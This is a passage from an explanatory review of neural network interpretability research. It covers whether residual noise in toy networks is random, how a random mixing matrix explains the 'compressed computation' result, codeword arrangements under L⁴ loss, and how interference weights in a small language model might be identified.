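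The extra size is concentrated in one corner of the table, where both the query and the key are large numbers. Gross and colleagues suspect that the training data cause this, and have given two versions of the explanation. Both start from the fact that the training sequences were chosen uniformly at random, so the maximum is 48 or more about 68% of the time and below 16 only 0.4% of the time.

One explanation is that large maxima influence training much more than small ones because they are more common. Gross made a related point to Filan, that the networks tend to do badly when the maximum is very small. The paper instead emphasises the gap between the largest number and the runner-up. If the maximum is 60, the next number is about 15 lower on average, but if the maximum is 8, the next number is only 2 or 3 lower. A little noise in the attention scores is therefore less likely to cause a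 mistake when the maximum is large, so training puts less pressure on the network to remove it.

The explanation based on gaps better fits where the extra noise appears. If frequency alone mattered, training should have reduced the noise most for large numbers, but the opposite happened. The paper offers its explanation only as a hypothesis. Researchers could test it by training new networks on sequences with the same gap at every maximum and checking whether the extra noise in the corner disappears.

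Whatever the cause, the pattern may be very simple. Random numbers whose typical size increased towards that corner would also produce a larger spread than random numbers with the same typical size everywhere. The comparison can't distinguish this from a more intricate arrangement. A short description of how the noise varies in size might account for all the structure and leave a remainder that looks random.

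The comparison also measured the size of the leftover, not the network's accuracy, so it is only part of a random replacement test. But fresh random numbers would disturb the attention scores less than the real leftover does, so they would probably do no harm. Gross told Filan that he thinks the network works better with only the rank-one piece in place of its full attention table. If he is right, the leftover is unhelpful and replaceable, even though it carries a trace of the data that produced it.

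### When a proof fails

The failure of the shorter proofs is weak evidence that the leftover is random, because a proof's success also depends partly on how much computation it is allowed and how well the explanation fits. The methods that use the least computation fail on the four matrices, but multiplying the matrices out gives a spread of exactly 1.85. Among the 151 networks, those with an attention table closer to rank one tended to get tighter bounds from proofs of the same length. In one group of proofs, the ratio between the two largest singular values accounted for 41% of the variation in tightness.

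A proof can also fail because the leftover contains structure that the researchers have not understood. In *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) proved upper bounds of 0.48 to 0.70 on relative errors that were actually 0.03 to 0.05. They attributed the difference to their incomplete understanding of how the network works.

Replacing the leftover with random numbers can help to separate these cases. If the network does as well with the random numbers, the proof is probably failing because it cannot rule out an unlikely worst case. If it does worse, the explanation has left out something that the network uses. One of the researchers behind the Max-of-K study has described very preliminary results of this kind for networks trained on modular addition, which means adding two numbers and keeping only the remainder after division. As the proofs became more compact,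 randomising the parts they treated as noise made the results deteriorate steeply, much as assuming the worst about those parts did. Only a narrow range of explanations seemed to leave noise that had no structure but that the researchers could not prove harmless.

The attention leftover in the Max-of-K network appears to fall within such a band, since random numbers would do at least as well and the proofs that need the least compute still fail. If the band is narrow in other networks too, most proofs will instead fail because the explanation has missed some structure. But the modular addition results were informal and came from toy networks, so they can't show how common either case is in larger models.

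*Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) applied the proof method to a 33-million-parameter language model that writes short stories. It used a crosscoder, a learned set of features that reconstructs the activations of many layers at once. The proof assumes that each neuron responds only to its strongest feature on a given input, and it counts the contributions of all other features as error. This error was too large to give a meaningful bound on the whole model, but the bounds within a single layer of neurons were meaningful.

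Much of that error comes from features that the crosscoder has already identified. On average, the strongest feature supplied only 30% of the total feature input to a neuron, measured by absolute size. Training the crosscoder with a penalty on the other contributions raised that share to 60%, with almost no loss in how well it reconstructed the activations. The language model itself had not changed, so a large part of what had to be counted as error in the proof depended on the choice of features.

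## What was the toy network with 100 functions and 50 neurons really doing?

The random-looking leftover in the Max-of-K network did little or nothing for accuracy, but in another toy network, random numbers lowered the loss. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) trained 50 ReLU neurons on a task that calls for 100 separate ReLU functions. The network had a lower loss than one that devotes each neuron to a single function, which suggested computation in superposition. In *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026) traced this advantage to a random matrix that the architecture accidentally added to the task. Stefan Heimersheim worked on both papers.

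### The task and the baseline

Each input is a list of 100 numbers. Each number is zero 99% of the time and otherwise drawn uniformly from between −1 and 1, so on average one feature is active. For each number xᵢ, the network has to output xᵢ + ReLU(xᵢ), which is 2xᵢ if xᵢ is positive and xᵢ if it is negative.

The network writes each input into a 1,000-dimensional space along its own random direction of length 1. Braun and colleagues drew these directions once and never trained them. A layer of 50 ReLU neurons, without biases, reads from this space and adds its results back into it. The network reads each output along the direction of the matching input. The original input also reaches the output directly, through a residual connection, which supplies the xᵢ in the answer, so the neurons only have to supply ReLU(xᵢ).

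The model was meant as a test case for parameter decomposition, which splits a network's weights into components. Braun and colleagues called its behavior "compressed computation" because they suspected that its solution depended less on sparsity than computation in superposition should.

Without superposition, 50 neurons can compute 50 of the functions exactly and ignore the rest. To find the loss of this half-the-features baseline, take an ignored feature that is active. The neurons contribute nothing, so the error is ReLU(x). Half the time x is negative and the error is zero. Otherwise the squared error is x², which averages 1/3 between 0 and 1. The average over both cases is

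½ ∫₋₁¹ ReLU(x)² dx = ½ × ⅓ = 1/6.

The other 50 features have no error, so the average over all 100 is 1/12, or 0.0833. (This is the loss per feature, meaning the mean squared error divided by the probability that a feature is active.)

The trained network reached about 0.06, according to a 2025 post by Bhagat and colleagues, also titled *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*. The network also treated all 100 features almost identically. When Braun and colleagues set a single input to 1, the matching output was about 1.6 instead of 2. They attributed the shortfall to the squared-error loss, because scaling the neurons' outputs up to the right level would have raised the total error. The network therefore seemed to compute all 100 functions at reduced strength, with each neuron contributing to several of them.

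### A second task hidden in the embedding

Let W be the table of random directions, with one row of 1,000 numbers for each input. The residual connection on its own turns the inputs x into WWᵀx. The diagonal entries of WWᵀ are all 1, because each direction has length 1. The other entries are the overlaps between pairs of directions, which are typically about 1/√1000, or 0.03. These overlaps exist because the directions are random and training could not adjust them. Crowding doesn't cause them, since the space has room for 100 perpendicular directions.

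The neurons have to supply whatever the residual connection leaves out:

x + ReLU(x) − WWᵀx = ReLU(x) + Mx, where M = I − WWᵀ.

Here I is the identity matrix, which leaves x unchanged, and M is the mixing matrix, which has zeros on its diagonal and the negated overlaps everywhere else. The network is therefore equivalent to a single layer of 50 neurons that learns the labels ReLU(x) + Mx. Bhagat and colleagues trained this simpler network and reproduced the original results.

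Suppose x₁ is 1 and the other inputs are zero. The residual connection passes 1 to the first output, as it should, but also about 0.03, positive or negative, to each of the other 99. The neurons have to add 1 to the first output and cancel the 99 small errors. The squares of those errors add up to about 0.1, which is not negligible. If a network used the half-the-features solution and didn't cancel the errors, its loss would be about 1/12 + 0.1/3, or 0.117.

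The 0.0833 baseline is therefore exact only when M is zero. Bhagat and colleagues point this out and use the figure only for comparison with the earlier paper. But taking M into account makes the result stranger, because M added errors and the network still reached a lower loss than the baseline for the task without M.

Braun and colleagues had checked whether the stray values in the outputs came mainly from the embedding's random directions or from the neurons, and found that the neurons contributed more. But this check only compared the sizes of the errors in the finished network, so it could not show that the overlaps had changed what the neurons were learning to produce.

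### Changing the mixing matrix

In the simpler network, the mixing matrix M is only a term in the labels, so it is easy to change. Bhagat and colleagues trained networks with four kinds of M.

| Mixing matrix | Loss on sparse inputs |
|---|---|
| Calculated from a random embedding | Below the baseline, as in the original model |
| Random and symmetric | Almost identical to the embedding case |
| Random and not symmetric | Below the baseline, by a smaller margin |
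| Zero | No better than the baseline |

A matrix calculated from overlaps is always symmetric, because feature 1 overlaps with feature 2 as much as feature 2 does with feature 1. The second row shows that hardly anything about the embedding matters besides this symmetry. A fresh random symmetric matrix with entries of a suitable size works just as well, if the network trains on it.

The last row is the most direct evidence against computation in superposition. If the network benefited from sharing neurons among 100 ReLU functions, it should still benefit when those functions are the whole task.

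Braun and colleagues had a different explanation for why the residual connection was needed. According to the 2025 post, they thought it helped training find a good solution but was not the reason that solution had a low loss. This was plausible, since a disturbance can sometimes move stuck training to a better solution. If they were right, a network that had already found the good solution should keep its advantage on clean labels. To test this, Bhagat and colleagues trained a network with a nonzero M, then set M to zero and continued training. The loss immediately jumped to the baseline or above it.

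They also varied the size of M's entries, which they drew from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. They trained a separate network for each of a range of σ values from 0 to 0.08. As σ increased, the loss fell almost linearly at first, reached its lowest point near σ = 0.03, and then rose.

The overlaps in the original embedding have a standard deviation of about 0.032, which is close to the best value. The 2025 post calls this a coincidence, on the grounds that Braun and colleagues chose 1,000 dimensions for unrelated reasons. But Braun and colleagues write that they chose this width because the trained network beat the baseline there, while narrower embeddings caused more interference and worse performance. An embedding of 100 dimensions would have overlaps of about 0.1, well above the best value. Choosing a width at which the network beat the baseline would tend to select a mixing matrix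 of a useful size, even if nobody knew the matrix was responsible.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, points out that these curves come from single runs, without reported seeds or error bars. So the exact position of the minimum is uncertain. The result for M = 0 has more support, because *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, 2026) also reports the half-the-features solution when the residual connection is removed and the squared-error loss is kept. The paper then changes the loss to repair the model.

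Bhagat and colleagues also found out why the original solution had seemed not to depend much on sparsity. Braun and colleagues had tested each network only on inputs as sparse as those it was trained on. When Bhagat and colleagues tested the networks across a range of sparsities, they found two solutions. If each feature was active up to about 5% of the time in training, the network spread every function over several neurons. At 20% or more, it gave about half the features a neuron each and barely responded to the others. This second solution also beat the baseline on dense inputs, because the network added a roughly constant amount to the outputs for the functions it ignored. Those functions have a positive average when many inputs are active, so the added amount made up for the network's missing biases. A hand-built network that did the same matched or outperformed the trained ones.

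### How extra errors can lower the loss

In the discussion under the 2025 post, one commenter remarked on how counterintuitive it is that cleaning up after the embedding makes the task easier. A case with two inputs and one neuron shows how this can happen. (The calculations in this part are approximations that do not come from Bhagat and colleagues.)

Suppose only one input is active at a time, and mixing adds m times each input to the other input's label, where m is positive. The two labels are 1 and m when x₁ = 1, and m and 1 when x₂ = 1. Let the neuron compute ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and add the same multiple of the result to both outputs.

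With no mixing, the best multiple is ½. The outputs are then ½ and ½ instead of 1 and 0, and the squared errors add up to ½. If the neuron computed one function exactly and ignored the other, the squared error would be 0 for one input and 1 for the other. That also averages ½, so sharing the neuron doesn't change the average error.

Mixing breaks the tie by making the labels for the two inputs more alike, so that one shared answer fits both better. The best multiple becomes (1 + m)/2 and the squared error falls to (1 − m)²/2. There is also a cost. When the active input is negative, the neuron is off and can't supply the mixing term, which adds an error of m². Averaged over positive and negative inputs of all sizes, the loss per feature is

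(1 − 2m + 3m²)/12.

This equals the baseline at m = 0, falls almost linearly at first, reaches 0.056 at m = ⅓ and returns to the baseline by m = ⅔. The curve has the same general shape as the one Bhagat and colleagues measured.

In the full network, a typical entry of M is only about 0.03, so pairing up inputs would not be enough to beat the baseline, and the neurons have to use many entries at once. We can describe this with eigenvectors, the directions that a matrix stretches or shrinks without turning. The factor for each direction is its eigenvalue, λ, and a negative eigenvalue also reverses the direction. A symmetric 100 by 100 random matrix has 100 perpendicular eigenvectors, with eigenvalues spread between about −20σ and 20σ. At σ = 0.03, thousands of small entries combine to give eigenvalues as large as 0.6.

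A first estimate treats the neurons as a linear layer. ReLU(x) is the same as x/2 + |x|/2, and |x| is uncorrelated with x because positive and negative inputs are equally likely. The linear part of the labels is therefore (I/2 + M)x. It has the same eigenvectors as M, with eigenvalues of ½ + λ. Fifty neurons can carry only 50 independent directions. Without mixing, every direction has the eigenvalue ½, and it makes no difference which 50 the layer keeps. With mixing, the layer can keep the directions with positive λ and drop the others. Each dropped direction adds an error proportional to (½ + λ)², which averages about

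¼ − 8.5σ + 100σ².

The error falls as σ grows because the dropped directions matter less. It rises again past σ = 0.042 because the most negative eigenvalues are then far enough below −½ to matter in the opposite direction.

The linear estimate gets the general shape right but not the details. It gives a loss of 0.125 with no mixing and never less than 0.095, so a purely linear layer could not beat the baseline. It leaves out that ReLU neurons can also reproduce some of the |x|/2 part. It also assumes that the layer responds as strongly to negative inputs as to positive ones. In the trained network, the input weights are mostly positive or zero, so a single negative input switches most of the neurons off.

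A better estimate assumes that exactly one input is active and that no reading weight is negative. For positive inputs, the layer then acts as a matrix of rank 50 or less (a sum of at most 50 rank-one pieces) that has to approximate I + M. For negative inputs it outputs nothing, although the labels still contain the mixing term. If the layer keeps the 50 directions in which I + M is largest, the loss is about

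(1 − 17σ + 300σ²)/12.

This has the same form as the formula for two inputs. None of the estimates in the table below is fitted to the experiments.

| Quantity | Linear estimate | ReLU estimate | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss with no mixing | 0.125 | 0.083 | About 0.083 |
| Best σ | 0.042 | 0.028 | About 0.03 |
| Loss with the original embedding | 0.097 | 0.064 | About 0.06 |
| Output for a single input of 1 (correct answer 2) | 1.4 | 1.6 | About 1.6 |
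| Loss right after a switch to clean labels | n/a | 0.092 | 0.083 or more |

The ReLU estimate fits well, which suggests the trained network gains from M in roughly this way. But the estimate is an idealisation. With 100 features that are each active 1% of the time, about a quarter of all inputs have two or more active features, and the estimate leaves out how these interact inside a neuron. It also doesn't describe how the 50 neurons split the computation.

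The same reasoning shows why the advantage had to disappear on clean labels, at least when only one input is active. The layer then has to approximate the identity matrix, which has rank 100. Any matrix of rank 50 differs from it by a total squared error of at least 50, which makes the loss at least 1/12. So no setting of the weights can beat the half-the-features baseline on such inputs.

### What the trained weights show

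If keeping the directions that M enlarges helps the network, its weights should line up with those directions. Bhagat and colleagues compared each neuron's read and write directions with the eigenvectors of M. Both sets of directions lay mostly in the 50-dimensional space spanned by the eigenvectors with positive eigenvalues. They matched the top 50 singular directions of I + M, the matrix in the ReLU estimate, slightly better.

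They also removed the ReLU, passed each eigenvector through the two weight matrices and measured how well its direction survived. The eigenvectors with the 50 or so largest eigenvalues came through almost unchanged, and the similarity dropped sharply after that. Which directions survived is more informative than how many, because 50 neurons can't preserve more than 50 independent directions, and M's singular values decline smoothly with no break at 50. However, about half of M's eigenvalues are positive, so "the 50 largest" and "all the positive ones" are nearly the same set in this network. Training with 30 or 70 neurons would distinguish between these descriptions.

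Individual entries show the same dependence on M. Multiplying the writing weights by the reading weights gives a 100 by 100 table of virtual weights from inputs to outputs, ignoring the ReLU. Its entries correlated strongly with the corresponding entries of M. The diagonal entries were also higher by a constant amount, presumably because each output has to include the ReLU of its own input.

Finally, Bhagat and colleagues tried to build the solution by hand. They factored the mixing matrix M using semi-non-negative matrix factorisation, which approximates a matrix by the product of two smaller ones and allows negative entries in only one of them. They then used the non-negative factor as the reading weights. The resulting network was not trained on the task, but it beat the baseline for a range of σ. The range was narrower than for the trained networks, and the loss was higher. M therefore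 contains enough information to build a network that beats the baseline, but the trained network may not use the same construction.

### Random origin, systematic use

The entries of M came from a random number generator and had no connection with the functions that Braun and colleagues wanted the network to learn. In the terms used earlier for the leftover, M is statistically random. But because M stayed fixed throughout training, the network could learn it. The network systematically favoured the directions that M enlarged and neglected the others.

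Someone who examined the trained weights without knowing about the embedding could easily miss this. In the table of virtual weights, they would see 100 large entries on the diagonal and 9,900 small ones elsewhere, of both signs and with no obvious pattern. The small entries would look like interference from squeezing 100 functions into 50 neurons. They would see the pattern only if they compared those entries with M.

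The particular numbers in M are arbitrary, as in Hänni and colleagues' layer of random weights, but the rest of the network has to match them. A network trained from scratch on a new random M does as well as before. If M changes but the weights stay the same, the loss should roughly double by the ReLU estimate, from 0.064 to about 0.125, which is worse than the baseline.

The network did share neurons between functions. Bhagat and colleagues found that it used combinations of neurons to compute every feature to about 70% of full strength. Their experiments show that this sharing lowered the loss only because of the mixing term. The comparison with the baseline had been the main reason to think that the network was computing 100 ReLU functions better than 50 dedicated neurons could, but on the clean task the network does no better.

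Bhagat and colleagues say they have not fully reverse-engineered the model, hence the "probably" in their title. They could not explain quantitatively how the virtual weights depend on M, and their hand-built network has less sparse weights than the trained one. In the 2025 post, they also report that lowering the rank of M raised the loss in some settings and lowered it in others. The sparse weights may limit errors when several inputs are active at once, since two inputs that share few neurons rarely interfere with each other, but nobody has tested this.

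## When training does produce computation in superposition, is the interference arranged or arbitrary?

On the 50-neuron task without the mixing matrix, training with squared error gives half of the functions one neuron each and the rest none. In *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim changed the loss to L⁴, and the network then computed all 100 functions with shared neurons. They also replaced the learned arrangement of neurons with others and found that it matters very little which neurons a function gets, but a good deal more how much the functions' sets of neurons overlap.

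### Why random codes can work

Theoretical work had already suggested that an arbitrary arrangement would work. In Hänni and colleagues' pair-detecting network, each feature connects to each of the d neurons with the same small probability p, so the readout for a pair averages over the roughly dp² neurons that both features connect to. A third active feature connects to only a fraction p of those neurons, so it shifts the average by about p.

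With 1,000 features, 10,000 neurons and p = 0.05, each feature connects to about 500 neurons, and each of the 499,500 pairs of features shares about 25. If both features in a pair are on, all 25 shared neurons output 1. A third active feature raises about one of them to 2, which moves the readout from 1 to roughly 1.05. If neither feature in the pair is on, an error occurs only when two other active features connect to the same one of the 25 neurons, and the average error is about 0.0025.

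A smaller p would reduce the interference but leave each pair of features sharing fewer neurons. If p were below about 1/√d, many pairs would share no neurons. Hänni and colleagues therefore set p somewhat higher, at log²m/√d for m features.

These sets don't have to be arranged, because a third feature very rarely connects to enough of a pair's shared neurons to cause a serious error. If a pair shares 25 neurons, a third feature would have to connect to at least 13 of them to push the pair's readout past the halfway point. The chance of that is about one in 28 billion. This chance falls exponentially as the number of shared neurons grows, while the number of ways to choose three features grows only as the cube of the number of features. A modest increase in width is therefore enough to prevent such errors for every combination.

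However, the proof shows only that random sets are good enough in a large network with yes-or-no features. With natural logarithms and 100 features, the formula for p gives a probability above 1 for any network with fewer than 450 neurons, so the proof leaves open whether a network with 50 neurons would benefit from a better arrangement.

### Why the loss matters

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim removed the embedding and the residual connection from the original network, so the labels are exactly ReLU(x), and made each input active 2% of the time instead of 1%. They also trained with the average fourth power of the errors (the L⁴ loss) instead of the average squared error.

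A fourth-power loss penalises large errors much more heavily than squared error does. An error of 1 counts as much as four errors of ½ under squared error, but as much as 16 under the fourth power. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim expected this to favour a network that gets every function slightly wrong over one that gets half of them completely wrong.

We can estimate the size of this effect. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, give a version of the Welch bounds that covers any linear readout of F features from d dimensions. Relative to a feature's own output, the squared leak into each other output averages at least

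(F − d)/(d(F − 1)).

For 100 features and 50 dimensions, this is 0.0101, so a typical leak is about 0.1.

Suppose that a single input equals 1, its own output is a, and the other 99 outputs each receive the minimum leak of about 0.1a. The squared errors add up to (1 − a)² + a², which is at least ½. As in the earlier case of two inputs and one neuron, sharing can at best match the half-the-features solution, which has an error of 0 for half the inputs and 1 for the rest, or ½ on average. The arrangement of the leaks doesn't change this, because squared error depends only on the sum of their squares. Inputs with several active features probably favour dedicated neurons, since a negative input can switch off a shared neuron that a positive input needs.

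With fourth powers, the loss depends on how evenly the network spreads the leaks. The table gives the estimated loss for a single active input at the best value of a.

| Solution | Squared error | Fourth power |
|---|---|---|
| Half the features | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Shared neurons, leaks follow a bell curve | 0.5 | 0.013 |
| Shared neurons, all leaks the same size | 0.5 | 0.006 |

Handling only half the features should therefore give about 40 to 90 times the loss of sharing. In the experiment, the solution that handled half the features had about 28 times the loss of the trained network. The estimate is probably too favourable to sharing because it ignores inputs with two or more active features, which make up about 60% of the data.

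Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also found sharing with exponents of 2.5, 3, 6 and 8, so it is not specific to the fourth power. To measure how evenly the error was spread across functions, they divided its standard deviation by its mean. This ratio was 0.999 with squared error, almost exactly what a network gets if it computes half the functions perfectly and ignores the others. It was between 0.028 and 0.046 for every higher exponent.

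Training also found the same solution when they restored the original 1,000-dimensional embedding but still left out the residual connection, so a random embedding was not responsible this time.

### The learned code

Most of the weights into the neurons are about −0.02, and the rest are about 0.34. The neurons with positive weights from a given input form that input's codeword. Each codeword has five to seven neurons, and each neuron belongs to 10 to 12 codewords. When one positive input is active, the neurons in its codeword fire and the ReLU sets the rest to zero.

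The output weights then approximately undo this encoding. They are nearly proportional to the pseudoinverse of the input weights (cosine similarity 0.996), which is the matrix that comes closest to inverting them. No exact inverse exists because the input weights map 100 inputs to 50 dimensions.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tested whether the codeword identifies a feature by moving the activations that one feature produced onto the neurons in another feature's codeword. They did this for every pair of features with codewords of the same length, and the second feature's output was always the largest. A feature's identity therefore depends on which neurons fire, and the exact strengths hardly affect it.

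For a single positive input x, the network's matching output is about 0.81x instead of x. A larger output would also enlarge the leaks into the other 99 outputs, so the shortfall on one output limits the errors on the rest. The estimate above gives a best slope of 0.76 if the leaks follow a bell curve and 0.82 if they are all the same size, both close to the measured 0.81.

### Replacing the code

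Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim then described the whole network with a list of codewords and three numbers. The first is the input weight for neurons in a feature's codeword, the second is the weight for all other neurons, and the third scales a pseudoinverse decoder. With this description, they could try any set of codewords, fit the three numbers and compare the loss with the trained network's.

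They generated random and regular codes, both with codewords of a fixed length. In the random codes, some neurons belonged to many more codewords than others. The regular codes assigned every neuron to the same number of codewords. They also reduced the overlaps in each kind of code by repeatedly picking two features and swapping one neuron between their codewords, keeping the swap if it did not increase the sum of the squared overlaps. They attempted 800,000 swaps per code. The designed codes in the table all have five neurons per codeword.

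| Codewords | Loss relative to the trained network |
|---|---|
| Random | 1.90 |
| Regular | 1.67 |
| Random, overlaps reduced | 1.36 |
| Regular, overlaps reduced | 1.12 |
| Taken from the trained network | 1.13 |

This random replacement test rebuilds the decoder to match each new code. Random codewords do about 15 times better than the half-the-features solution, so Hänni and colleagues' idea works reasonably well at a size their proof doesn't cover. But their loss is about 70% higher than that of the trained codewords in the same description. Regular codewords with reduced overlaps close that gap completely.

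Which neurons are assigned to a feature is largely arbitrary, but how the codewords overlap is not. The trained code performs like one whose codewords were deliberately spaced apart, although the paper doesn't directly compare its overlaps with those of random codes.

Spacing probably helps because it limits the number of feature pairs that share two or more neurons. If each of 100 features gets five of the 50 neurons at random, about 355 of the 4,950 pairs will share at least two. The near-pseudoinverse decoder roughly subtracts the average overlap, which is about half a neuron. A pair that shares no neurons is then half a neuron below the average, and a pair that shares one is half a neuron above it, so both should leak by similar amounts. A pair that shares two is one and a half neurons above the average, so it should leak about three times as much. Because the penalty grows with the fourth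 power of the leak, that pair's penalty should be about 81 times as large.

The same reasoning may explain why five neurons was the best length for a designed codeword. In a regular code of that length, 2,250 pairs of codewords could share exactly one neuron and the other 2,700 none, which would make nearly all the leaks the same size. With six neurons per codeword, some codewords would have to share at least two neurons. Each codeword would contain 15 pairs of neurons, so 100 codewords would need 1,500 different pairs to avoid this, but 50 neurons form only 1,225.

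The interference can therefore be replaced only if the new draw obeys the same constraint and the decoder changes with the code. The swap experiment implies that a new code with the old decoder would produce the outputs of the wrong features.

### What three numbers leave out

A complete description must list the codewords as well as the three numbers. Specifying which five of the 50 neurons form a codeword takes about 21 bits, so listing 100 codewords takes about 2,100 bits. Reproducing this particular network requires that list, but the short procedure for generating spaced-out codewords is enough to build a network that works nearly as well.

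Even with the right codewords, the loss is 13% higher than in the trained network. Part of the difference comes from the individual input weights. The positive ones vary around 0.34 with a standard deviation of 0.06. At least some of this variation is useful, although it could easily be mistaken for noise. When Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim fitted every input weight separately and kept the pseudoinverse decoder, the excess loss fell from 13% to 5%.

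Neurons that belong to more codewords tend to have lower positive weights, and this accounts for about 67% of the variance. But it can't be the full explanation, because the fitted weights varied about as much in a regular code, where every neuron belongs to the same number of codewords.

The decoder also accounts for some of the difference. Keeping the three-number encoder but training the decoder freely reduced the excess loss to 6%. Replacing the decoder in the finished network with a scaled pseudoinverse raised the loss by 15%, but a network trained with a pseudoinverse decoder from the start was only 5% worse. The input and output weights had evidently adjusted to each other, so the small irregularities in one can't be judged separately from those in the other.

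A natural next test would be to shuffle the positive input weights among themselves and then refit the decoder. If the loss stayed the same, only the spread of the weights would matter. If it rose, their positions would also matter, in a way nobody has yet explained.

### Does the arrangement matter in larger networks?

Borobia and colleagues trained 400 small networks, with up to 400 neurons each, on this task and variants of it. They compared codes trained with the fourth-power loss against untrained codes made of dense random directions rather than sparse codewords. At 50 neurons, the average squared leak under the best linear readout was 0.06% above the theoretical minimum for the trained codes and about 2% above for the random ones. Training has almost no room to lower the average, as with the random directions in 256 dimensions, so a code can be close to the minimum without any learning.

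Training improved the worst case. Borobia and colleagues calculated how many features could be active at once with a linear rule still able to detect every feature reliably. With 50 neurons and 100 features, the limit was 4 for the trained codes and 3 for the random ones. With 400 neurons and 800 features, the limits were 10 and 8.

The relative advantage of trained codes over random ones shrank as the networks got wider. Before rounding to a whole number of features, the score for trained codes was 42% higher at 50 neurons, 36% at 100, 29% at 200 and 18% at 400. If the trend continued, random codes would eventually be almost as good, and the arrangement might be unimportant in very wide networks. But every network trained for the same number of steps, so the widest ones may have had too little training to arrange their codes well.

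How close the network is to its capacity could also matter. Adler and Shavit's limit for 50 neurons is on the order of 50²/log 50, or about 640 features, ignoring an unknown constant. The network with 100 features is probably well below it. Near the limit, specifying what a network computes would take most of the information in its weights, which would leave less room for arbitrary codewords.

### Other trained networks

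Computation in superposition can look quite different on other tasks. Two other studies of trained networks are directly relevant to whether the learned arrangement is random.

In *Neural Networks learn Bloom Filters*, Gibson (2026) trained a small ReLU network to identify which tokens were active in its input. The network received a weighted sum of a few tokens' embeddings and had to assign equal probability to those tokens, whatever their weights, and zero to all others. It learned a binary codeword for each token, with no visible pattern in which neurons each codeword used. The positions of the large entries in the input and output weights matched perfectly.

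The network behaves much like a Bloom filter, a data structure that records each item in a set by switching on several randomly chosen bits. To check whether an item is in the set, the filter tests whether all of that item's bits are on. It never misses an item in the set, but it occasionally reports an absent item as present because other items have switched on all of its bits. In the network, if the active tokens cover 40% of the neurons and each codeword has eight neurons, an unrelated token has a chance of 0.4⁸, or about one in 1,500, of being covered completely.

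Interference in this network is therefore usually harmless but occasionally serious. When a false positive occurs, the extra token gets about the same probability as the real ones. Overlap between the active tokens' codewords makes false positives less likely, because tokens that share many neurons cover fewer neurons in total and are less likely to cover another token's codeword by accident. However, too much overlap across the whole vocabulary would make tokens hard to tell apart.

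Gibson can't yet fully explain why the probabilities are so nearly equal. The post also doesn't compare the learned codewords with newly drawn random ones, so it leaves open whether the learned codewords only look random or could also be replaced by random ones.

*Compressed Computation* (Newgas, 2025) trained networks on Hänni and colleagues' pairwise task, typically with 100 inputs, 1,000 neurons and three active inputs at a time. Every neuron in the solution read every input, so there were no small codewords. Each neuron gave each input one of two weights, typically +0.1 for about three-quarters of the inputs and −0.25 for the rest, in no apparent pattern.

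For any pair of inputs, the neurons then fall into four groups. The table gives the output of a neuron in each group, assuming a bias of 0.05 and no other active inputs.

| Weights from inputs 1 and 2 | Share of neurons | Neither on | Only 1 on | Only 2 on | Both on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.1, +0.1 | 56% | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| +0.1, −0.25 | 19% | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.25, +0.1 | 19% | 0.05 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
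| −0.25, −0.25 | 6% | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the readout averages each group, adds the first and last averages, subtracts the middle two and multiplies the result by 4, it gets 1 when both inputs are on and 0 otherwise. Other active inputs add noise to individual neurons, but averaging removes most of it.

Newgas argues that this dense solution can beat the sparse one because each pair can use all the neurons instead of a small shared set. Each neuron is noisier, but the readout averages over many more of them. The argument is approximate and applies best to wide networks with few active inputs. At the size used here, Hänni and colleagues' formula would connect each neuron to about two-thirds of the inputs, so the sparse solution would not be sparse either. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, also favours spreading a computation over many neurons. The network kept sharing neurons among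 pairs even when it had enough to give each pair its own.

Random values can nearly replace the trained input weights on this task. When Newgas froze the input weights at random values and trained only the rest, the network learned a similar readout. The two-valued weights gave a lower loss than the random ones, but only by a constant factor. This fits Hänni and colleagues' proof that purely random input weights can support the same task. Newgas's readout also has a separate adjustable weight from every neuron to every output, which helps it adapt to the first layer's output.

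Neurons can be shared without superposition. One toy network with six neurons has to decide whether a first name and a last name together belong to one of eight famous athletes. A superposition solution would assign several athletes to each neuron and count how many neurons fire. The trained network did this with some of its neurons, but others worked in pairs. In each pair, every first name has an arbitrary score and the matching last name has the negative of that score. The two scores cancel for a correct name, and any mismatch leaves a positive or negative remainder that makes one of the two neurons fire.

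Two neurons of this kind can recognise any number of names, as long as no first or last name appears twice. The score for "Ruth" must be the negative of the score for "Babe", but nothing determines whether "Babe" should score 1 or 3, so each weight seems random when viewed alone. The two scores could be redrawn together without affecting recognition, but changing only one would make the network reject the correct name. In a trained two-neuron version, adding random noise of about 10% of each weight's size lowered accuracy, though further training restored it.

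## Which connections in a trained language model are interference?

In the toy networks, researchers chose the functions each network should compute, so they could check the weights against a known answer. Nobody has such an answer for a language model. A strong connection between two features may reflect something the model learned from text, or it may exist only because the features share dimensions. In July 2025, Olah and colleagues proposed two ways to tell these cases apart and tried them on toy networks. Turner, Wu and Batson then applied one of them to a small language model in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*.

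### Two definitions

Under the first definition, described earlier, interference is the difference between a trained network's table of virtual weights, U, and the ideal table, U*. The second uses each entry's effect on the loss:

ΔL(Uᵢⱼ) = (loss with Uᵢⱼ set to zero) − (loss of the unchanged network).

An entry with a positive ΔL is a real weight, and every other entry is interference.

An error that happens to help counts as interference under the first definition but not under the second. The 2023 Anthropic note that introduced ideal weights suggested that stray contributions between weights can sometimes help.

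Both definitions take a lot of compute to apply in full. With ten million features, U* would have 10¹⁴ entries to train, and the second definition would require 10¹⁴ separate removals. But the second definition is more practical because researchers can apply it to a sample of weights without constructing U*.

### What the toy networks showed

As described earlier, two small reconstruction networks that Olah and colleagues trained from different seeds agreed on their 100 real weights but not on their 9,900 interference weights, even after longer training had made the interference more regular. This is what we would expect if the task determines the real weights and the seed determines which features overlap. (The seed controlled both the starting weights and the sample of training data.)

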